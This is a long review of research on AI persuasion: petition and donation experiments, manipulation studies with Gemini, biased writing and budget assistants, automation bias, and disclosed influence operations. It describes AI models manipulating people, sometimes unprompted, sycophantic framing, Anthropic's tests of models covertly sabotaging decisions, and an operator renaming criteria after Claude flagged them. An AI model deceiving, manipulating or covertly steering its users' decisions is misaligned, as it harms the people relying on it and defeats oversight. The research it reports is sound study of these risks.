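In the fourth of these experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could again donate any part of it. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave that time.

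*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested an action closer to politics than giving up a few pence of an unexpected bonus. The researchers asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive AI conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

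Changing people's opinions and getting them to act seem to be different skills. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best approach for getting signatures let the model combine techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act, and raised signing by 23.7 points. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who had.

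So the effects on opinion in the other experiments are a poor guide to what people would do. They could overstate the danger if people agree with a chatbot and then do nothing. They could also understate it, because a group may not need to change minds if it can use AI to find people who already agree and get them to act. But the experiments give no reason to think that a chatbot could get people to take serious risks or harm others, since signing a petition takes a minute and almost anyone might do it.

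### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They randomly divided participants into three groups. The first talked with a version of the model Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The second talked with a version that had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The third read cards with arguments for one side.

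The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. After giving a final opinion, participants could act on it, for example by signing a petition, investing a small bonus, or spending it on a trial of a supplement. The supplements, investment funds and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The researchers had another AI model check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The model therefore did some manipulating without being told to, which is relevant to misaligned systems, although here people had supplied the goal.

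Instructing the model to manipulate people made little difference to what they believed about policy. The versions with and without these instructions both changed more opinions than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. For investments, the version with the instructions was better at strengthening views that people already held, but no better at reversing them or getting people to invest. Its clearest advantage was on health, where it reversed more opinions than either the cards or the other version. The version without the instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements. Participants found the model repetitive on this topic, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

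Participants tended to be persuaded less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked another group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For instance, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

These results are hard to compare with the others because the comparison group read cards that were also one-sided. The experiments therefore measured what a biased conversation adds to biased reading material, and a weak result can mean that the cards worked well. They also counted everyone who moved in the intended direction as a success, whether they responded to a trick or to a good argument. Responses in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures, which is a reason for caution about research that used only British or American participants. King (2026), in *Protecting people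 from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in these controlled experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them, although Google uses the same tests to check its models against a critical capability level for manipulation.

### The same ability can correct false beliefs

If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people relevant information, they should also be able to talk people out of errors. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Conversations with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers followed them for two months. This is a demanding test of whether conversation can improve judgement, because people who believe conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence.

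Costello and colleagues later found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Both findings fit what the larger experiments suggest about accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that because people cannot recognise false claims, whether AI persuasion is truthful will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and controls the system.

An overall assessment should compare AI with what people would otherwise have read or heard. Switching to a chatbot whose claims are 80% accurate would leave someone better informed if they had mostly been reading fabricated news, but worse informed if they had been reading a careful newspaper.

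### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have the conversation and how long they stay persuaded. A simple estimate multiplies the three:

overall shift = effect per person × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot talks to 5% of all voters and moves them by 4 points, and half of that effect lasts until election day. With these invented figures, the overall shift is 0.05 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. If that shift translated directly into votes, a candidate would gain 10,000 votes in an election with 10 million voters. If they all came from one rival, the margin would change by 20,000, which would decide only a very close election.

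Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the example | Calculation | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.1 points |
| The whole effect lasts | 4 × 0.05 × 1 | 0.2 points |
| The effect per person is 12 points | 12 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.3 points |
| The chatbot reaches half of all voters | 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 point |
| All three changes together | 12 × 0.5 × 1 | 6 points |
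| No change, but a rival chatbot moves the same voters 3 points the other way | (4 − 3) × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.025 points |

Reach has the most room to grow, since it could in principle rise twentyfold. It is also the hardest thing for a campaign to buy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to buy it. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. In the first, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. (The chatbots had instructions to build rapport and listen, and the models were older, which may explain why they did not beat people as the AI models did in 2026.)

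The researchers then placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a $1 reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or about 0.04 votes per 100 adults reached.

Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. They assumed that chatbots would keep their full experimental effect in real use but that advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts. Using the median estimate, 14%, would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote and make chatbots the more expensive option.

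Evidence from real campaigns is another reason to discount large experimental effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They also ran nine new experiments, which again averaged zero. Voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, hear from both sides, and are busy with other things. Early contact did persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect tended to fade before the election.

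There were exceptions. The brief *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. AI could make such testing cheaper, so an average effect of zero in past campaigns doesn't guarantee the same in future ones.

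The zero average also comes from campaigns that had to interrupt people, which an AI company doesn't have to do. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. A company that slanted its assistant's answers could reach a large part of the electorate without buying advertisements. The effect per conversation would probably be smaller than in the experiments, because someone who asks one question about a tax plan isn't taking part in a 14-minute debate. But the effect might last longer, because the same person could return the next day.

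Competition might not cancel this out. Participants in these experiments heard one side in each conversation, so the results don't show what happens when rival chatbots approach the same voter. If both parties use equally good systems, most of the effect could disappear, as in the last row of the table. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has equal access to these systems, the companies that build them could still decide which positions their models will argue for.

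Even the 6-point shift in the table, which requires everything to go right for the persuader, would change who wins an election but not whether another is held. The arguments for catastrophe depend on such shifts recurring, or bringing in a government that then removes the means of correction. The calculation also does not fit a small group of officials, because an assistant that they all use reaches 100% of the people who matter. But paid volunteers with little at stake are a poor guide to how officials would respond, since officials have expertise, colleagues and responsibility for the result.

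## Experiments on officials and others who decide with AI advice

In the election example, a chatbot had to talk with 500,000 voters to gain 10,000 votes. On a seven-member committee split four to three, changing the mind of one member of the majority reverses the decision. Influence over a few officials could therefore matter more than a small shift across a whole electorate, if AI advice can change officials' decisions at all.

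Experiments on voters can't settle how AI advice affects officials, because the voters are given an argument, while an official usually asks an assistant for help with a task, such as summarising forty reports or drafting a memo. The danger then depends on which facts the assistant selects and how it frames them, how far the official relies on the result, and whether anyone checks it.

### Selecting and framing the facts

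In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among four services. Each person proposed a division, sent it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. Without telling participants, the researchers had given some chatbots a liberal slant and others a conservative one. They compared these with a neutral chatbot.

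People moved towards the slant even when it went against their own party. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points:

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes differed clearly from those of people who used the neutral chatbot: both parties' changes for education, the Democrats' for veterans and the Republicans' for public safety. With $100 million to divide, the Democrats would have cut education by $5.7 million after exchanging about five messages with a chatbot.

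The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. This resembles the minister's briefing, in which every sentence was true. About 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that this protected them. But comparing people who noticed with people who didn't gives only weak evidence, because the groups were small and noticing wasn't randomly assigned. The experiment also used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured only immediate effects.

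The user's own prompt can also tilt the advice. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, asked chatbots policy questions and changed details such as the name of the minister who would receive the briefing. In some cases this reversed the position that the chatbot said was based on the best available evidence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, and found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. That figure doesn't measure the advice's effect on decisions. But a minister who already dislikes inspections might well receive a one-sided briefing even if nobody has tampered with the assistant.

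### Writing with a slanted assistant

Some assistants influence people just by suggesting how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media argued in its favour about twice as often as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

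Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant's slant called its suggestions unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed did. Convenience explains part of the effect, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences wrote differently from people without an assistant. The difference appeared from the first sentence, so gradual persuasion probably doesn't explain it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that it arises because writers stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen.

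Later experiments found the same effect on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That equals about 12 points on the 0-to-100 scale used in the persuasion experiments. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and people remained highly susceptible when warned that the AI could make mistakes.

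A ministry therefore can't remove this influence just by requiring officials to write every word themselves. But unlike an analyst, the participants didn't have to defend their text to a colleague who knew the subject, and they took the surveys right after writing.

### Anthropic's sabotage test

In these writing and budget experiments, researchers deliberately biased the AI, as a malicious controller might. A misaligned system could also mislead people to pursue its own goals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "decision sabotage" to describe an AI system covertly steering an organisation's decisions by shaping the information its decision-makers see.

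Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of whether a model could covertly steer people's decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions that depended on more material than they could absorb without AI help. The researchers told some versions of the assistant to lead people to the wrong decision without seeming suspicious, and some of these versions pushed harder than others. A control version did not try to influence anyone. Participants then rated how suspicious they found the assistant.

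People who used the most aggressive version of the assistant reached the correct decision less often but became more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the attempt to manipulate them, or discovered it when they checked the assistant's work. Others accepted the advice without question, so Anthropic suggested that apathy or excessive trust might explain the mistakes better than skilful manipulation. It concluded that the small, artificial test gave no new reason to fear a catastrophe from the models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

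The test also measured only whether a model could mislead people on request, not whether it would do so unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues ran much larger experiments on a newer model, and their results were also uneven.

Checking worked in Anthropic's test because the decisions had correct answers. A budget has no correct answer, so a mayor who notices that her adviser is biased still has to guess how far to correct for it. Many government decisions depend on both checkable facts and judgment. Analysts could look up how many near-accidents the laboratories had reported, but the minister would still have to judge how much weight to give them.

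### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting its advice despite evidence that the advice is good. Both can be fatal. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' habit of relying on automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

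Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing it was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these percentages measure how often people relied on it, which was only sometimes a mistake.

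People may rely on AI more when they have no clear way to check an answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials where a biased AI system disagreed with them.

A system's good record can also increase the danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports Barnes's account of how people could come to trust an assistant too much.

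### Cadets, soldiers and judges

Researchers have run few experiments with working officials. Kahn and colleagues came close by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They analysed the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%.

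Those figures understate the problem because the total includes trials in which the AI system was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all the trials analysed, though many participants may have been confident in their first answer.

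The cadets' training may have protected them, but so may their greater skill at the task (they got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%) or the fact that they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the testing covered the question they were deciding, but they would give the same trust to an assistant that answered honestly in tests and slanted its answers on a single subject.

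Experienced personnel may be even more cautious. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

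Resistance that grows with the stakes is good evidence against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. This evidence applies less well to a slanted threat assessment that an officer reads weeks before any strike, because the assessment contains no recommendation that the officer could reject.

The largest experiment with serving officials took place in Pakistan's courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant with only general training about technology, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant used it four times as much as those who received it with general training. In a district with a typical share of judges who had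 both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly. The judges' written opinions contained more AI-generated text, but the researchers found little evidence that religious or gender bias changed.

AI can also help courts check facts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases that courts decide without a defence because the defendant never responded. The assistant cited its sources so that users could check them, and it reduced errors by up to 62% on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The effect on judges' own decisions seems smaller. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal courts, concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

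Both court assistants were designed to help. The Pakistani experiment shows that judges will include AI text in binding decisions, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an assistant misleading them. Researchers could hardly test that on real defendants, so the evidence would have to come from serving judges deciding invented cases.

### Several advisers, one model

Officials may not need exceptional judgement if the process around them is good. *The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025), which did not study AI, found that legislators reason about policy no better than the public. Yet they seem to hold accurate beliefs about a bill by the time they vote on it, which the study attributes to legislative institutions and processes. Committees, opposing parties and rival agencies can each bring different information to a decision, and each has another chance to catch a mistake.

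That protection depends on the reviewers making separate judgements. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a slant in a briefing, which is close to the rate at which the public followed wrong advice in the aircraft task. In a share *s* of cases, all the reviewers adopt the judgement of one AI model, which also misses the slant 20% of the time. In the remaining cases they judge independently. With *n* reviewers,

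chance that everyone misses the slant = *s* × 0.2 + (1 − *s*) × 0.2ⁿ

| How often reviewers adopt the model's judgement | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| In a quarter of cases | 20% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| In half of cases | 20% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Always | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If reviewers defer to the model in only a quarter of cases, ten reviewers do hardly better than three, because adding reviewers can't bring the chance that they all miss the slant below *s* × 0.2. The calculation also understates the risk of sharing a model, because it assumes the slant is accidental. If the same controller had slanted both the briefing and the model that reviewers use to check it, the model would miss the slant nearly every time.

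Buying assistants from rival suppliers would help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models from different families gave similar answers to questions of legal interpretation, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. This agreement is welcome if the models are right, but if they share a mistake, several matching briefings will look like independent confirmation, as the Curveball reports did.

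Comparing rival models can expose a bias that one company added, but not one that every model learnt from similar material. Guarding against a shared bias requires people or evidence outside the models.

At least one reviewer could write down her own view before consulting an assistant. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he does this himself. Ministries could also keep officials' prompts with the finished briefings, since no one could tell from the briefing alone that a different minister's name would have produced the opposite advice. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues were able to study how judges used the assistant because the system kept its chat logs.

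A rival agency is most useful when it gathers its own facts. The UN inspectors in Iraq could test Curveball's story because they visited sites instead of rereading reports about them. The laboratory inspectors in the ministry example do the same job, but the minister's order would end their visits.

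## What has been observed in elections, influence campaigns and everyday use

Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from AI companies that have banned accounts, from elections in which campaigns used AI, and from records of ordinary conversations with AI. Little of it compares people exposed to AI influence with similar people who were not, so it can show what people tried to do with AI, and sometimes who saw the results, but rarely whether the AI changed anyone's decision.

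### What AI did for influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed campaign to change what a target audience believes or does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude. The company disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026.

Most of the operators used Claude as a cheap substitute for office staff. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator supplied talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for a local radio station, Lengo Songo. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score journalists' articles against political criteria, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

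A French advertising firm used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The firm sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and Anthropic thinks it took positions according to who was paying. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that generated fake news in fixed batches for rural supporters of the Awami League party. A second program scheduled the videos on YouTube long in advance.

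One operation came closer to the private conversations that worried Barnes. People linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent then posed as him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. The operators also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent changed anyone's mind.

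OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two cases. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees who seem to have known nothing about the Russians wrote much of its published material (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors (KJZZ, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). In the other, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish and pitch their articles. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles.

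OpenAI said that AI made both groups more efficient and fluent but that their methods largely resembled those of operations before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. That fits the persuasion experiments, where AI's advantage also seemed to come from writing faster.

### How many people the campaigns reached

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category 1, content stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories mean that it reached more platforms and wider audiences. The last two rows of this table give OpenAI's ratings, and the others give Anthropic's:

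| Operation | Main use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Writing posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| French firm's invented news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Building tools to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| MEK-linked campaign | Impersonating an activist and profiling people | 2 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Writing plans, manuals and tailored content | 3 |
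| Fake news in Bangladesh | Generating headlines and stories | 3 |
| Campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates | Writing briefs, testimony and dossiers | 3 |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts and managing staff | 4 |
| Iran's invented journalists | Editing and pitching articles | 4 |
| Russia's fake research centre | Writing internal reports and forging documents | 5 |

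Anthropic did not rate its ninth case, in which four people used Claude to write for Russian state media. Some of that material aired.

The operations with the widest reach used the existing audience of a radio station or an established news outlet. Those that relied on fake accounts and invented websites mostly reached few people outside their own networks. AI had made the content cheap to produce, but campaigns still had to find readers. Estimates of AI's effect on elections also treated an audience as the hardest thing to obtain.

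The operation is the first rated Category 5 that OpenAI has disrupted. None of the five cases in its May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Category 5 rating reflects public comments by politicians. In Peru, the operators posed as a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. In Bolivia, the operators spread a fake recording in which an official seemed to announce that the government would cut off water to La Paz. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, relaying NBC News, reports that the government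 issued a denial.

At least one AI-assisted operation got politicians to react, but neither reaction was a binding decision, and Bolivia's denial was a correction. The Polish politician may also have needed little persuading, since Bandera was already hated in Poland. AI also contributed little, because tricking the schools required only a false identity and a plausible request.

The scale measures exposure, so it would miss influence over a few powerful people. The operation directed by the United Arab Emirates profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and compiled dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Its operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic describes such testimony as delivered in its summary of trends, but says in its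 account of the case that it can't confirm the material reached its audience. The operation's rating would probably be no higher even if one dossier had changed a senior official's mind.

### Why the disclosed cases are a biased sample

Companies can report only the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators used AI as a shortcut, which helped expose them. A more careful group could run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company would see its prompts. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that banned users have done this.

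An AI company that catches an influence operation sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much larger covert effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the same person plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but OpenAI could not stop the person from seeking help elsewhere.

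These gaps suggest that the reports understate the problem, but other features of the sample exaggerate it. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so a typical operation is probably less impressive. Operators also boast. The Russians, for example, asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could claim credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

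An operation may also have had low reach either because its content interested no one or because the company banned the operators before they found an audience. Anthropic, for example, says it disrupted the French firm's network early. We can't infer from such cases what an operation would achieve if nobody stopped it.

The reports also leave out influence that matters to the ministry example, because threat teams look for customers who break the company's rules. They would not normally investigate whether the company itself had slanted its assistant, or whether thousands of honest users were drifting towards the same mistaken view.

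### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard it can be to isolate AI's part in an election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, although most polls had placed him far behind the leaders. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

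Two days earlier, Romania's president had declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active shortly before the vote, and influencers took payment to post material that helped Georgescu, without labelling it as political advertising. The documents also recorded more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but the court's reasons for annulling the vote did not include altered ballots.

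The court's ruling referred to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, along with undeclared funding. But the public evidence is mainly about coordinated accounts, paid influencers and hidden money, none of which requires generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system, itself a form of AI, helped to spread the videos, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that AI-generated propaganda decided the result.

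Accounts differ on who was behind the campaign. Officials pointed to Russia, while the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him. Nobody has shown how many of his votes were due to TikTok rather than to anger at the established parties.

The case also shows a risk in relying on courts as a safeguard. Within two weeks, judges cancelled millions of votes over what they saw as manipulation, on evidence that outsiders could not fully check. Election authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won. A government that wanted to escape a defeat could make the same accusation. Fear of hidden influence can therefore damage self-government even when the influence itself had little effect.

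### From the 2024 elections to the 2026 midterms

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that widespread fears of AI disrupting the 2024 elections were overblown. They argue that more misinformation has little effect when people's attention is already scarce, and that the people who consume most of it tend to seek it out. They also argue that better fakes add little because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them, and that tailored messages face the same obstacles as other campaign messages, including voters' settled loyalties.

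Their argument about demand remains useful, but campaigns in 2024 had barely started using the technology. Spending on AI-generated political adverts in the United States was then about $50,000. It reached more than $187 million for the midterm elections of November 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost.

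One AI advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Strategists told KPBS that the adverts were often too absurd to persuade anyone. A Republican strategist expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI adverts from ordinary ones.

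Their judgement may be right, but the results don't establish it. A candidate who lost by 5 points might have lost by 6 without the adverts, in which case the adverts worked. Measuring their effect would take a randomised experiment. The midterms do show that one side's heavy use of AI adverts didn't overcome a national swing that polls had predicted.

Foreign and hidden campaigns seem to have had the same trouble finding an audience as the operations in the company reports. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that Cyabra, a firm that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined about 274,000 posts on six races and linked roughly one in nine to inauthentic activity. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, one of the four platforms studied, so counting posts can make fake accounts look much more prominent than counting views does.

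These assessments are early, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some interference may have gone unnoticed. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that the Trump administration dismantled government teams that had worked against election interference, so the United States also has fewer people looking for it. OpenAI and Anthropic set up monitoring centres for the midterms, so more of the monitoring is now done by companies that make the AI tools.

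Election results also wouldn't show a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA is the bigger threat. He also said that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented. In a survey cited by KPBS, about 61% of Americans said they were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. That worry could itself weaken trust in a fair result, but a single survey can't show whether trust has fallen or whether AI is the reason.

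### A forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that past influence campaigns are a poor guide to future ones. It describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could join online communities and make an opinion look popular by having many apparently independent members express it. People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think, so a false consensus might persuade them where a single message would not.

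Several parts of this forecast already exist. The agents in the MEK-linked campaign kept long-term memory files and could keep working without a person directing each session. The Malaysian platform ran about 1,000 accounts and had a routine that made each one look genuine before use. In Bangladesh, one person's software produced stories with little supervision.

Nobody has documented a swarm that combines these abilities, adapts to a real audience and changes that audience's opinions. Swarms might reach more people by joining conversations already under way, which fake news sites can't do. But they would still have to get past the platforms' detection systems, and rival swarms might cancel one another out. A swarm's success could also be hard to detect, because its effect would look like an ordinary change in public opinion. The forecast is plausible, but the low reach of today's fake accounts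 is a reason to doubt that it has already come true.

### Assistants and feeds in everyday use

Influence operations involve someone who wants to deceive. To look for harm without such a person, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could lead the user to see reality less accurately, adopt judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

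| Type | Example | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | Claude confirms a user's belief that others are persecuting them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgement | Claude tells a user that their partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action | Claude writes a whole personal message and the user sends it | About 1 in 6,000 |

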